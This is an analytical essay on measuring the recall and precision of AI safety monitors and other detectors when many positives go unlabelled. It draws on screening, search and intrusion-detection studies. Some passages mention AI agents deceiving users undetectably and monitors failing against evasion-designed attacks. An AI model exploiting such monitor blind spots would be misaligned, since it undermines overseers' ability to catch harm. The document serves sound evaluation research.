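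The problem is most obvious when a system's output helps determine the reference labels it is tested against. The commentary *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists* criticises a study of AI software for X-rays of cats and dogs because the study counted the software's output in the vote that decided the right answer. Using a separate grader from the same developer carries a less direct version of the same risk.

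Using graders from different developers may reduce the overlap. When Li and colleagues replaced two of their three OpenAI graders with models from Anthropic and Google, the panel's accuracy at telling correct analyses from incorrect or partly correct ones rose from 66% to 71% for one model and from 74% to 81% for another. They treat this comparison as exploratory, and the Google model gave usable answers in only about a quarter to a third of cases.

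Prediction-powered inference would correct the error on average, because expert readers would sometimes find a hazard that both models missed. But with 50 such hazards among 999,000 unflagged transcripts, they would have to read about 20,000 transcripts to find one.

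## Does the choice change the threshold or the preferred detector?

Operators use evaluation scores mainly to decide where to set the threshold and which detector to run. Counting unlabelled cases as negatives makes these scores wrong, but if it lowers them all by the same factor, the best threshold and the best detector will still score highest. When incidents are reported at random, precision falls by the same factor at every threshold, though whether the team then picks the right threshold depends on its rule for choosing.

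### Thresholds chosen from incident reports

These are the four settings of the worked example, scored with the 50 reported hazards as the only positives. The last two measures are explained below.

| Flagged | Recall | True precision | Measured precision | True F1 | Measured F1 | Recall² / share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 18% | 72% | 18% | 0.29 | 0.18 | 648 |
| 200 | 40% | 40% | 10% | 0.40 | 0.16 | 800 |
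| 1,000 | 60% | 12% | 3% | 0.20 | 0.06 | 360 |
| 5,000 | 84% | 3.4% | 0.84% | 0.06 | 0.02 | 141 |

Suppose a company wants to catch as many hazards as it can, so it uses the lowest threshold with a precision of at least 10%. The setting that flags 1,000 transcripts qualifies, with a true precision of 12%. But its measured precision is 3%, so the company would choose the setting that flags 200. Recall would then be 40% instead of 60%, and the detector would miss 40 more hazards.

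Dividing every precision by four keeps the settings in the same order, but it means that a floor of 10% on measured precision requires a true precision of 40%. A team that knew the label frequency could lower its floor to 2.5% and choose correctly. Chance can also make the choice worse. The setting that flags 200 cases just meets the 10% floor, with 20 reported hazards among its flags. If people had reported a different random 50 of the 200 hazards, there is a little over a 40% chance that fewer than 20 would be among those flags. A team using the 10% floor would then choose the setting that flags 50 cases, which has a recall of 18%.

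A team without a precision target might choose the threshold with the highest F1 score. F1 is the F-measure with equal weight on precision and recall. If $T$ is the number of true positives flagged, $A$ the number of alerts and $P$ the number of positives, it can be written as

$$F_1 = \frac{2T}{A + P}$$

With random labels and a label frequency of $c$, this becomes

$$\text{measured } F_1 = \frac{2cT}{A + cP}$$

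The $c$ in the numerator lowers every setting's score by the same factor. The $c$ in the denominator shrinks the $P$ term from 200 to 50, so the number of flags matters more and strict settings gain relative to looser ones. Measured F1 is highest at 50 flags (0.18, against 0.16 at 200 flags), but true F1 is highest at 200 flags (0.40, against 0.29 at 50).

In 2003 Lee and Liu proposed a criterion that avoids this error. It divides the square of recall by the share of cases flagged. Let $R$ be recall, $q$ the share flagged and $\pi$ the prevalence. Precision equals $R\pi/q$, so

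$$\frac{R^2}{q} = \frac{\text{precision} \times R}{\pi}$$

Prevalence is the same at every threshold, so the setting with the highest value on the left side also has the highest product of precision and recall. The evaluator can calculate the left side from the labelled positives and the number of flags, without knowing prevalence or label frequency. In the example, the left side is highest at 200 flags (800 against 648), the setting with the best true F1. However, the product and F1 can rank settings differently, since a setting with 90% precision and 29% recall has a higher product than one with 50% precision and 50% recall, but a lower F1.

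Lee and Liu's criterion still depends on a small number of reports. It chooses the wrong setting when more reports fall in the top 50 transcripts than in the next 150. On average there are 9 in the first group and 11 in the second, but by chance the first group has more about a quarter of the time. Measured F1 leads to the wrong setting about two-thirds of the time. In a pool ten times larger with the same proportions, the error rate would fall to about 5% for Lee and Liu's criterion but rise to about 95% for measured F1.

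### Alert budgets and false positive rates

A team with a fixed alert budget can set the threshold without labels. If staff can read 1,000 alerts, the team lowers the threshold until the detector flags 1,000 transcripts. The labels matter only if someone asks whether the budget should be larger.

A limit on the false positive rate is nearly as safe. If the team picks the lowest of the four thresholds with a false positive rate of at most 0.1%, it picks the one that flags 1,000 transcripts, whether it uses the true rate (0.088%) or the measured rate (0.097%). But at very strict limits, the error can change the choice. A limit of 0.002% allows the threshold that flags 50 transcripts if the team uses the true rate (0.0014%), but excludes it if the team uses the measured rate (0.0041%).

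A limit that remains valid when labels are missing can still be far too loose. In this pool, even a 1% false positive rate means about 10,000 false alarms.

Some intrusion detectors set their threshold using only data assumed to be harmless. *Where the Numbers Come From* (Moon, Kim and Pyeon, 2026) audited detectors that model a computer's processes, files and network connections. One common rule is to raise an alarm for anything that scores above the highest score from a harmless period. If that period contains $n$ items and later harmless items come from the same distribution, each later item has a $1/(n+1)$ chance of triggering a false alarm, so the amount of harmless data sets the false alarm rate. When Moon and colleagues kept only part of one day's harmless data, the median number of false alarms rose from 2 to 464, although the detector and its test scores had not changed.

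Hidden positives can badly distort this rule, because a single high-scoring one sets the threshold. Suppose a team takes 100,000 random transcripts from the worked example, treats them all as harmless, and sets the threshold at their highest score. On average, only about nine of the other transcripts would score above it, and six or seven of those would be hazardous. If the team first removed the 20 or so real hazards from its sample, the threshold would be lower and the detector would catch about three times as many hazardous transcripts, assuming hazardous and harmless transcripts are evenly mixed within each score band.

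### Thresholds chosen from alert review

When staff judge only the 1,000 transcripts flagged at the default threshold, the known positives are the 120 hazards among them. Measured recall at each setting is then a share of those 120:

| Flagged | True recall | Measured recall | True precision | Measured precision, with unread transcripts as negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 18% | 30% | 72% | 72% |
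| 200 | 40% | 67% | 40% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 100% | 12% | 12% |
| 5,000 | 84% | 100% | 3.4% | 2.4% |

Measured recall is 100% at the current threshold wherever that threshold lies, so a recall target does not stop the team from tightening the threshold too far. Suppose the team wants the strictest setting with a recall of at least 40%. From these labels, it would correctly choose 200 flags. But staff would then review only 200 alerts in the next batch of similar traffic and find 80 hazards, 36 of them in the top 50. Measured recall at 50 flags would be 45%, so under the same rule the team would tighten the threshold to 50 flags, where true recall is 18%. In the next review, measured recall at 50 flags would be 100%.

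These labels can't justify lowering the threshold either. Going from 1,000 flags to 5,000 catches 48 more hazards, but the evaluator would count all 4,000 extra flags as false alarms. The decision depends on how many hazards those extra flags contain, which the evaluator can estimate without knowing total recall by checking a random sample. A sample of 500 would contain about six hazards.

Alert review works well for the stricter settings. Its precision estimates are correct at 50 and 200 flags, and it overstates recall by the same factor at both, so the ratio of the two recall figures is also correct. The company requires precision of at least 10%, so alert review would lead it to the correct threshold of 1,000 flags, which incident reports had ruled out.

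A safety classifier that blocks whatever it flags has the same blind spot. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) point out that the share of traffic it blocks can't reveal the harm it misses, because it lets that harm through. They instead train small models on the classifier's internal state, using labelled examples of passed and blocked traffic, to estimate the chance that each verdict is wrong. In their tests, this raised an alarm for all ten kinds of harmful content held out of training, and the median alarm came when the new content made up 11.5% of traffic. The hazard in the worked example makes up 0.02%, so those tests are little evidence that the method would detect it.

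### Comparing two detectors without knowing the total

An earlier example compared the default detector, which catches 120 hazards in 1,000 alerts, with a second one that catches 90. The two will usually flag many of the same transcripts, so staff can read each transcript once and record which detector flagged it. Suppose they find this:

| | Transcripts read | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by both detectors | 400 | 70 |
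| Flagged only by the first | 600 | 50 |
| Flagged only by the second | 600 | 20 |
| Total | 1,600 | 140 |

As before, the second detector's recall is 0.75 times the first's, however many hazards the pool contains. The ratio of their false positive rates is also known, at 910 to 880, because both detectors were run on the same negatives. The 70 hazards that both detectors caught don't help to show which has the better recall. Of the 70 that only one detector caught, the first caught 50. If the detectors were equally good at catching hazards, a split this uneven would occur only about once in 2,000 times.

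The team can also weigh the costs without knowing the total number of hazards. Let each hazard caught be worth $v$ and each false alarm cost $w$. The first detector's advantage is then

$$v(120-90) - w(880-910) = 30v + 30w$$

so it is better for any positive $v$ and $w$. If the second detector had needed only 500 alerts to find its 90 hazards, it would have raised 410 false alarms, and the advantage would be $30v - 470w$. The first would then be worth running only if catching one more hazard justified about 16 false alarms.

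The team can't determine from either calculation whether the better detector is good enough. A ratio of 0.75 could mean recalls of 60% and 45%, or 6% and 4.5%.

Incident reports would usually lead to the same choice. If 50 of the 200 hazards are reported at random, the first detector catches more of them than the second about 98% of the time. Both detectors flag 1,000 transcripts, so measured precision and F1 rank them in the same order. Defenders of simple scoring are right about this case. If the detectors flagged different numbers of transcripts, F1 could reverse their order, as it did with 50 and 200 flags.

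Reviewing only the first detector's alerts is much less fair. The 70 hazards that both detectors catch are counted correctly, but the other 20 that the second detector catches count as false alarms. Even a better detector that catches 150 hazards in 1,000 alerts, 100 of them shared with the first, would look worse. Its measured recall would be 100 out of 120, or 83%, against 100% for the first, and its measured precision would be 10% against 12%. If the alerts of the detector already in use are the only source of labels, its measured recall is always 100%, so no other detector can score higher.

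In general, let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the shares of each detector's true positives that carry a label. Then

$$\frac{\text{measured recall of second}}{\text{measured recall of first}} = \frac{a_2}{a_1} \times \frac{\text{true recall of second}}{\text{true recall of first}}$$

Missing labels reverse the order of the detectors only if $a_1$ and $a_2$ differ by a larger ratio than the detectors do. In the last example, $a_1$ is 1 and $a_2$ is two-thirds, a ratio of 1.5, while the second detector leads by 150 to 120, a ratio of 1.25.

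### Rankings of search engines

Researchers who study pooled collections have looked for such reversals for decades. Zobel (1998), in *How Reliable are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?*, examined the TREC results and found that the relative performance of systems appeared reliable, but that the recall estimates were too high because the judges had probably never seen many of the relevant documents. Scores usually changed little; *Overview of EIREX 2010* (2012) gives Zobel's differences as 0.5% to 3.5%, with some of up to 19% in the TREC-3 collection.

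*Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* tested this more strictly by asking people to judge documents the original pool had left out. The TREC-8 collection dates from 1999 and has 50 topics. Its judges had assessed 86,830 documents, drawn from the top 100 results of 71 searches. More than 20 years later, the researchers ran five new searches, three of them with neural networks, and pooled the top 50 results with those of 52 old searches that had not contributed to the first pool. TREC judges then read the 3,842 documents in the new pool that nobody had judged and found 158 relevant.

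The researchers ranked all 134 searches twice, with the old judgements and with the enlarged set, and compared the two rankings by Kendall's τ. If $C$ pairs of systems keep their order and $D$ pairs swap, then

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

A τ of 1 means the rankings are identical. It was 0.9991 for precision in the top ten results and 0.9933 for mean average precision, where only about 30 of the 8,911 pairs swapped order. Average precision fell slightly for the searches the paper lists, because more of the extra relevant documents were missed than found, but the rankings hardly changed.

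Some single topics show larger changes than the averages do. On one topic with 28 known relevant documents, the judges found four more, and one neural search rose 53 places. A company that cares about one rare kind of hazard is closer to this single topic than to an average over 50 topics.

The new searches were also mediocre. The best neural one ranked 51st or 52nd, depending on the judgements used, so the test shows little about how a new system far better than its rivals would score under the old judgements. The paper says such a system is possible but unlikely, since it would have to find many unknown relevant documents and rank them above most of the known ones. The paper limits its claim to TREC-8 and similar collections, with deep pools from varied and effective searches.

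Rankings can stay nearly the same even when many labels are lost. In a second experiment, the researchers removed 1,131 of the 4,728 relevant documents, the ones that only searches with human help had found. New pools, which included the neural searches, recovered fewer than 100 of them. Yet τ between the original and new rankings by mean average precision was 0.98. The searches with human help were so much better that they stayed ahead without those documents, and the automatic searches had never found them. The same loss could have changed the order if the leading systems had been close.

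Later collections give mixed results. *Overview of the TREC 2022 NeuCLIR Track* (2023), a report on a cross-language search competition, left each search out of the pool in turn and scored it as if it were new. Kendall's τ was close to 0.99. But a team's searches tend to resemble each other, so its other entries had usually put the same documents in the pool. The paper therefore also removed all of each team's entries together, which it calls a more adequate test, and argues that the correlation was still high enough for fair evaluation.

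In *Relevance Assessments for Web Search Evaluation*, removing one group's contributions to the pools disrupted the ranking of systems. That group had contributed 5,857 documents that no other group had found, and without them its searches scored far too low. Effective systems were affected less when assessors started with the documents that the most systems had returned and ranked highly. A good new system is likely to find those documents too. A hazard detector built to catch what existing detectors miss would benefit least from this judging order.

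Scores can also become less reliable the further down the ranking an evaluator looks. *How Much Freedom Does An Effectiveness Metric Really Have?* (2023) checked 27,390 result lists from 110 search systems, with each list cut off at 100 documents. It found unjudged documents in 68.7% of the lists, with the first at rank 46 on average. The paper advises caution about scores that use all 100 results but considers scores based on the top 20 reasonably reliable. *Assessing Efficiency-Effectiveness Tradeoffs in Multi-Stage Retrieval Systems Without Using Relevance Judgments* explains that a comparison is unlikely to be biased if people have judged every document that counts towards the scores. To apply this to two hazard detectors, an evaluator would read the same number of top-ranked alerts from each.

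### Rankings of protein-function predictors

Biologists have a similar problem with programs that predict what a protein does, because databases list only the functions that researchers have already established. Jiang, Clark and colleagues (2014), in *The impact of incomplete knowledge on the evaluation of protein function prediction*, worked out how F1 changes as the missing entries arrive. Let $F$ be the F1 measured on the incomplete list, $R$ the recall, and $\rho$ the number of missing positives for each known one. If recall is the same on the missing positives, F1 changes by

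$$\Delta F = F\rho \times \frac{2R - F}{2R + F\rho}$$

In the incident-report situation, $\rho$ is 3 because there are 150 hidden hazards and 50 known ones. The formula raises the measured F1 from 0.18 to 0.29 at 50 flags and from 0.16 to 0.40 at 200, so the 200-flag setting now correctly scores higher. F1 always rises under this assumption, but the size of the increase depends on the recall of the setting or detector.

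Jiang and colleagues consider lower recall on the missing entries more realistic, since developers train their programs on limited and perhaps biased knowledge. They simulated 50 known and 50 missing entries, with recall halved on the missing ones, and found a much smaller effect on F1. A short calculation shows that, with recall halved on the missing positives, F1 rises if the program makes more predictions than there are known positives and falls if it makes fewer, so the changes tend to be modest.

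Small changes can still alter the choice. If the detector in the worked example caught hidden hazards half as often as reported ones, F1 would stay at 0.18 at 50 flags but rise from 0.16 to 0.25 at 200 flags, so the team would still have chosen the wrong setting from the incident reports.

Laboratory evidence suggests that incomplete lists can mislead comparisons between real programs. *The impact of incomplete knowledge on evaluation* (2009) describes a benchmark built by testing predictions about which yeast genes help to form mitochondria, the parts of a cell that produce energy. The programs scored better on this benchmark than on the incomplete records. But the size of the improvement varied between programs, so comparisons based on the incomplete records were unreliable, even between programs trained on the same data. This is stronger evidence about rankings than the simulations because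 it uses new experiments instead of an assumed recall, though it covers only one biological process.

*Phylogenetic Profiling*, however, reports that its main conclusions hold even though counting unlisted functions as false positives biases its scores. The paper tests how much input data one prediction method needs by comparing versions of the method given different amounts. These versions probably miss similar positives, so their label shares are more likely to match than those of two unrelated programs.

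In the main competition for protein function prediction, teams submit predictions and the organisers score them on proteins that gain experimental annotations after the deadline, according to *On the state of protein function prediction*. The fourth round compared 148 methods from 70 groups after a five-year wait. An AI company could likewise freeze each detector's scores and use later incident reports to compare the detectors. No developer could tune a detector to reports that didn't exist yet, but the reports might still over-represent the kind of hazard that one detector finds best. In *A critical assessment of Mus musculus gene function prediction*, every program performed markedly differently on newly annotated mouse genes than on genes held back from the existing records.

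### The same alarms under different attack lists

In intrusion detection, the same alarms can get very different scores depending on which items are listed as positives. Moon and colleagues scored 994 alarms that the detector ThreaTrace raised among 357,173 items from one test system. They used two lists of items involved in the attack, ThreaTrace's own and one from another detector, Orthrus. They also compared two ways of counting. Strict scoring counts an alarm as correct only if the flagged item is on the list. Neighbourhood credit also counts detections within two connections of a listed item, and ignores false alarms in the same area.

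| Attack list | Listed items | Strict precision | Precision with neighbourhood credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThreaTrace | 12,852 | 0.7% (7 of 994) | 93.8% |
| Orthrus | 46 | 0.9% (9 of 994) | 3.7% |

Moving from the long list to the short one slightly raises strict precision but cuts the figure with neighbourhood credit from 93.8% to 3.7%. Neighbourhood credit also changes the denominator, so 93.8% is not the share of alarms that were real. Of the 994 alarms, seven are on ThreaTrace's own list.

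For another detector, MAGIC, switching lists lowered precision from 94.4% to below 0.1%, even though the alarms were the same. Much of this drop occurs because the first list contains many more items. A team that requires at least 10% precision would accept MAGIC's threshold under the first list and reject it under the second. Moon and colleagues do not claim that either list is correct, and they did not test whether switching lists would change the ranking of the nine detector families in their main comparison.

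They did find a case in which scores were badly inflated and the order stayed the same. Developers often save several versions of a model during training and report the one that does best on the test labels. Moon and colleagues replaced that version with the last one saved and measured the effect on a score from 0 to 1 that summarises how many attacks a detector finds at each level of precision:

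| Test system | Detector | Best version on test labels | Last version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CADETS | Orthrus | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| CADETS | Velox | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| THEIA | Orthrus | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| THEIA | Velox | 0.76 | 0.42 |

Scores fell by around half, but Orthrus stayed ahead on CADETS and Velox on THEIA. This supports the view that wrong scores can still lead to the same choice of detector, although the error here came from using test labels to select versions, not from missing labels. The preferred detector also differed between test systems, which correcting the scores on only one system would not have revealed.

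### Detectors that change places at strict thresholds

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) changes little when labels are missing, and so does accuracy when the hazard is rare. This makes them attractive for comparing detectors, but both can give the higher score to a detector that does poorly at the threshold the operator will use.

*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, used fully labelled test data to compare language models that reason in writing before classifying a text with the same models answering directly. Reasoning generally improved accuracy, but for a model trained to detect unsafe text, it lowered recall at a 1% false positive rate from 40.0% to 13.8%, averaged over the test sets. Reasoning pushed scores towards 0 or 1 even when the model was wrong, so a strict threshold couldn't separate confident false alarms from real hazards. In one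 example, the model's estimated probability that a safe text was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as it reasoned.

At its default threshold, the reasoning version wrongly flagged an average of 15.3% of safe texts, which would mean about 153,000 false alarms among the million transcripts. Chegini and colleagues found that averaging the scores from both modes kept most of each mode's advantages.

An alert budget can also change the preferred detector. On a third test system, Moon and colleagues found that the detector Kairos had a higher average score than Orthrus (0.154 against 0.120), although the uncertainty ranges overlapped. But an analyst who read only the 100 highest-scoring items would have found every attack with all ten trained versions of Orthrus and with four of the five trained versions of Kairos.

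Even a 1% false positive rate may be too high for comparing detectors of a hazard as rare as the one in the worked example. At the recalls Chegini and colleagues measured, a detector would catch 80 of the 200 hazardous transcripts when it answers directly and about 28 when it reasons, with roughly 10,000 false alarms in each case. A team that can read 1,000 alerts would need to compare the two modes at a false positive rate below 0.1%, where the ranking could change again.

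## Do the known positives resemble the missed ones?

A team can choose between two detectors without knowing how many hazards either one misses. To state a detector's recall, the team must either audit a random sample of the unflagged transcripts or assume that the known hazards resemble the unknown ones. The incident-report situation was designed so that this assumption held, so measured recall was right on average, at 60%.

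Suppose instead that people report the hazards that are easiest to notice, and that the detector flags 45 of the 50. Measured recall is now 90%. The detector still flags 120 of the 200 hazards, so it catches only 75 of the 150 that nobody reported. Let $K$ be recall on the known positives, $H$ recall on the hidden ones and $c$ the label frequency. Then

$$\text{true recall} = cK + (1-c)H$$

which is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5, or 60%. The reports reveal $K$ but not $H$. If $H$ could be anything from 0 to 100%, true recall could be anything from 22.5% to 97.5%.

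Estimates of the total number of hazards and of precision will also be wrong. If staff have confirmed the 120 flagged hazards and trust the recall estimate of 90%, they will calculate a total of 120/0.9, or about 133, and expect 13 missed hazards when there are actually 80. Measured precision is 45 in 1,000, or 4.5%. Dividing that by the label frequency of 25% gives an estimated precision of 18%, but the true figure is 12%.

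The problem is which positives have labels, rather than how few do. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) simulated several ways of selecting cases for labelling. When selection depended only on whether a case was positive or negative, precision changed but sensitivity did not. When selection favoured easy or hard cases, the estimates differed from those for the full population.

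### Why known positives tend to be easier

A hazard is recorded because a person or system noticed it, and whatever made it noticeable often makes it easier for the detector to find too. A user who states a plan plainly is more likely to alarm a friend, a moderator and a classifier than one who only hints at it. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) found a similar overlap between monitors and the language models they protect, since both treat explicit wording as a sign of harm.

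People can also report only the harm they can see, so a user whom an agent has successfully deceived will not know to report it. Positives taken from an earlier detector's alerts are limited to the kinds of case that detector could find, and a new detector trained on them will probably find the same kinds.

Companies test monitors against reports. A commenter in a forum discussion of OpenAI's *How we monitor internal coding agents* notes that the monitor reportedly flagged everything employees had independently reported, along with other behaviour. The commenter calls employee reports "a pretty low bar" and asks how the monitor does against attacks designed to evade it. The objection is sound because, although catching every reported case rules out some serious failures, the monitor could still have low recall on behaviour that employees wouldn't notice.

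### Cancers found at screening and cancers found later

Breast screening provides unusually good evidence, because many cancers that radiologists don't find at screening are diagnosed later. Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, ran a commercial AI system on X-rays taken by Norway's national programme between 2004 and 2021. Two radiologists had originally read each examination without the AI, and had found 5,977 cancers, the known positives. Doctors diagnosed another 1,812 "interval cancers" in women whose screening had not led to a cancer diagnosis, nearly all within two years of the screening.

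| Examinations flagged by the AI | Recall on cancers found at screening | Recall on interval cancers | Recall on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 63.5% | 8.1% | 50.6% |
| Top 3% | 81.5% | 19.0% | 67.0% |
| Top 10% | 92.8% | 38.2% | 80.1% |

An evaluator who knew only about the cancers found at screening would overstate recall by 13 to 15 points at each setting. The error is this small because those cancers make up 77% of the total. If radiologists had found only a quarter of all cancers, as in the incident-report situation, the same two recall figures at the 3% setting would give an overall recall of 35%.

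AUC hardly changes when a rare hazard's labels are missing at random, but it can be too high when the labelled positives are easier to detect than the other positives. Hovda and colleagues found that AUC fell from 0.974 to about 0.92 when they included interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings.

Some interval cancers grow after the scan, so the scan did not miss them. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the scans of 119 Swiss women who later had interval cancers and saw signs of cancer in 37 of them (31%). If the same share applies in Norway and only visible cancers count, recall at the 3% setting is about 76% if the AI flags visible and invisible cancers at the same rate, and about 80% if every interval cancer it flagged was visible. Both figures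 are much closer than 67% to the 81.5% for known positives. Evaluators of AI monitors similarly have to decide whether to count deception that leaves no trace in the transcript.

The cancers found later were also more aggressive. Among invasive cancers with a recorded grade, 37% of the interval cancers had the highest grade, compared with 20% of those found at screening. Missed positives can therefore be harder to detect without being less serious, although those in the Ugandan heart study were milder.

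Two detectors with the same recall can therefore leave very different problems behind. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) examines a related effect in a statistical analysis that used AI labels to identify job postings for remote work. Removing the labels' false positives changed the estimated coefficient only from 0.086 to 0.077, and the paper attributes the bias entirely to the misses. To separate the number of misses from their pattern, it also reassigned the same number of misses at random, keeping recall unchanged.

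Progress on known positives may not extend to the missed ones. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) compared two versions of another AI system on Norwegian scans. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, so the miss rate on these known positives appeared to halve. The share of interval cancers given the highest score barely changed, from 45.0% to 44.5%.

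One way to test recall is to wait for hidden positives to surface. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) evaluated Google's system on 115,973 British mammograms with 39 months of follow-up. The AI's sensitivity was 54.1%, against 43.7% for the first radiologist to read each scan, and it detected 25.0% of the interval cancers. These figures are probably low partly because a long follow-up counts more of the cancers diagnosed later. Waiting for incident reports is less reliable for AI hazards, because a successful deception may never be discovered, whereas a tumour that keeps growing eventually causes symptoms.

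### Comparing sources of positives

An evaluator can test the assumption by computing recall separately for each source of known positives. In this version of the worked example, the company also has the hazards that an older detector found in the same million transcripts:

| Source of the positives | Known positives | Flagged by the current detector | Measured recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current detector's own alerts | 120 | 120 | 100% |
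| User reports | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| Older detector's alerts | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| Random audit of 100,000 transcripts (average result) | 20 | 12 | 60% |

If the user reports and the older detector's finds were both random samples of all hazards, the recall estimates based on them would differ only by chance. A gap as wide as the one between 90% and 70% would arise less than 1% of the time, so the team could reject the assumption of random sampling for at least one source before reading any new transcripts. But it couldn't conclude that the lower estimate was right, since both are above the true recall of 60%.

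Agreement between sources is weaker evidence than disagreement. If reports and old alerts had both given 90%, it might be because users and the older detector catch the same obvious cases.

*Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of 20,000 real mental-health conversations, reports results from different sources separately. A language model judge searched conversations that a safety classifier had passed for suicidal thoughts or self-injury, and clinicians checked what it found. The resulting count of confirmed failures depends on what the judge can recognise. Clinicians also read 600 conversations drawn at random from the whole service, without knowing the automatic verdicts. From this sample, the study puts an upper limit of 3/600, or 0.5%, on the share of all conversations that contain a missed risk.

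A limit of 0.5% would allow up to 100 missed conversations in 20,000. Like the elusion rate in a legal search, it doesn't give recall. *Beyond Simulations* doesn't estimate the rate of missed risk and acknowledges that both automatic systems and both clinicians could miss the same conversation.

An audit can also show which positives reach the records. For *Adverse Events in Hospitals*, the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) had reviewers read the records of 770 randomly chosen patients. The patients were all covered by Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, and had left hospital in October 2018. Investigators later searched the hospitals' own reporting and surveillance systems for the harmful events identified in this review. The hospitals had failed to capture half of them, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient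 Harm Events* (2025).

With transcripts, a team would check which hazards from a random audit users had reported. The share reported directly estimates the label frequency, and the team can compare the reported hazards with the unreported ones. In the worked example, if an audit found 20 hazards, users would have reported about five of them, which is enough for a rough estimate of the label frequency but too few for a detailed comparison.

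### Planted threats at airports

Evaluators can avoid searching for positives by creating their own. Airports do this because real bombs and guns are rare in luggage. A system called threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon into the live image of a passenger's bag. The security officer reports a threat or clears the bag, then gets feedback. An officer's hit rate is the share of planted threats they detect, which is recall on the planted cases. Under European Union rules, officers at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

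The measurement is valid for real threats only if they look like the planted ones. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 images with planted threats from a European airport where the average hit rate was 88%. After correcting for their deliberate oversampling of missed images, they found that 34% showed a visual flaw or an unrealistic scenario. In some images, the weapon seemed to pass through another object. Screeners also described guns lying on top of a small purse, which is an unrealistic place to hide one.

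If officers caught every flawed image, their hit rate on the other 66% would be (88 − 34)/66, or about 82%, so the flaws alone can have inflated the overall 88% by at most six points. Flaws were much more common when the system placed the threat among loose items in a tray (65%) than in a bag (8%). Among the bags, flaws were less common in the more difficult images, so the flawed ones were probably easier to spot.

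Planting threats also changes the conditions of the test. Riz à Porta and colleagues note that people detect fewer threats when threats are rare, and that projection makes them more frequent and keeps officers alert. The hit rate therefore applies to officers who regularly see planted threats. Planting could have the same effect on people who review a program's alerts, though not on a program with a fixed threshold.

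Covert tests, in which someone carries a real or simulated weapon through the checkpoint, avoid the image flaws but can overstate officers' performance if the officers know a test is coming. *Aviation Security* (Grover, 2016), testimony to the US Senate from the Government Accountability Office, describes covert tests by the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs American airport screening. Local staff had usually organised the tests. When the TSA hired a contractor to repeat them at 40 airports, officers performed worse than in the earlier results, which had probably overstated their performance. The TSA said the contractor's first results appeared to confirm its concern that local tests had not stayed secret.

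A high score on planted cases is harder to interpret than a low one, because an officer who misses a gun on top of a purse will probably miss a well-hidden one too, but an officer who catches it may still miss the hidden one. GAO's *Aviation Security* reports that the TSA concluded in 2017 that planted images were effective for keeping officers vigilant but not for designing their training. For that, the agency would rely on covert tests, focused training sessions and intelligence about current threats.

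A team can plant known hazards among the cases that an AI monitor reads and count how many the monitor flags. The team can plant as many as it likes, so the result can look very precise. If the monitor catches 900 of 1,000 planted cases, the 95% interval around 90% is only about two percentage points either way. That interval applies only to hazards like the planted ones. Planting another 10,000 of the same kind would make it narrower but no more relevant to hazards of other kinds.

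### Capture and recapture

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. An evaluator can use two detectors as the two catches.

The current detector finds 120 hazards, the older one finds 100, and 70 are in both groups. Let $n_1$ and $n_2$ be the numbers that the current and older detectors find, $m$ the number that both find, and $P$ the unknown total. If the older detector's finds are like a random sample of all hazards, the current detector catches the same share of them as it does of the total:

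$$\frac{m}{n_2} = \frac{n_1}{P}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \text{estimated } P = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

The estimated total is 120 × 100/70, or about 171 hazards, so the team would conclude that the current detector misses 51 hazards and has a recall of 70%. The true total is 200, so the detector actually misses 80 and has a recall of 60%.

The direction of the error follows from the same quantities. Let $R$ be the current detector's true recall, so that $n_1 = RP$, and let $R' = m/n_2$ be its recall on the older detector's finds. Then

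$$\text{estimated } P = \frac{n_1}{R'} = P \times \frac{R}{R'}$$

The estimate is too low whenever the current detector catches a larger share of the older one's finds than of all hazards. Here $R'$ is 70% and $R$ is 60%, so the estimate is 200 × 0.6/0.7, or about 171. The two detectors would share about 60 finds if they caught hazards independently, but they share 70 because they tend to catch the same kinds of cases.

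The estimate can also be too high. If the detectors specialised in different hazards and shared only 50 finds, it would be 240. For detectors built from similar models or trained on similar examples, too much overlap is more likely than too little.

The usual confidence interval for these counts, about 157 to 186, excludes the true total because the formula accounts for chance but not for detectors that tend to find the same kinds of hazards. The method also leaves out hazards that neither detector can find. If the pool contained another 100 of those, all three counts and the estimate of 171 would stay the same.

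Splitting the hazards into groups can help. In the earlier variant with 100 hazards in English and 100 in other languages, the current detector found 80 and 40 of them. Suppose the older detector found 75 and 25:

| | True total | Current detector | Older detector | Both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 100 | 80 | 75 | 60 | 100 |
| Other languages | 100 | 40 | 25 | 10 | 100 |
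| All, without splitting | 200 | 120 | 100 | 70 | 171 |

Within each language, the detectors catch hazards independently, so the two separate estimates are right and add up to 200. The combined estimate is too low only because both detectors do better in English. Making separate estimates, like weighting reports by language, works only if the team has recorded the feature that makes some hazards harder to find.

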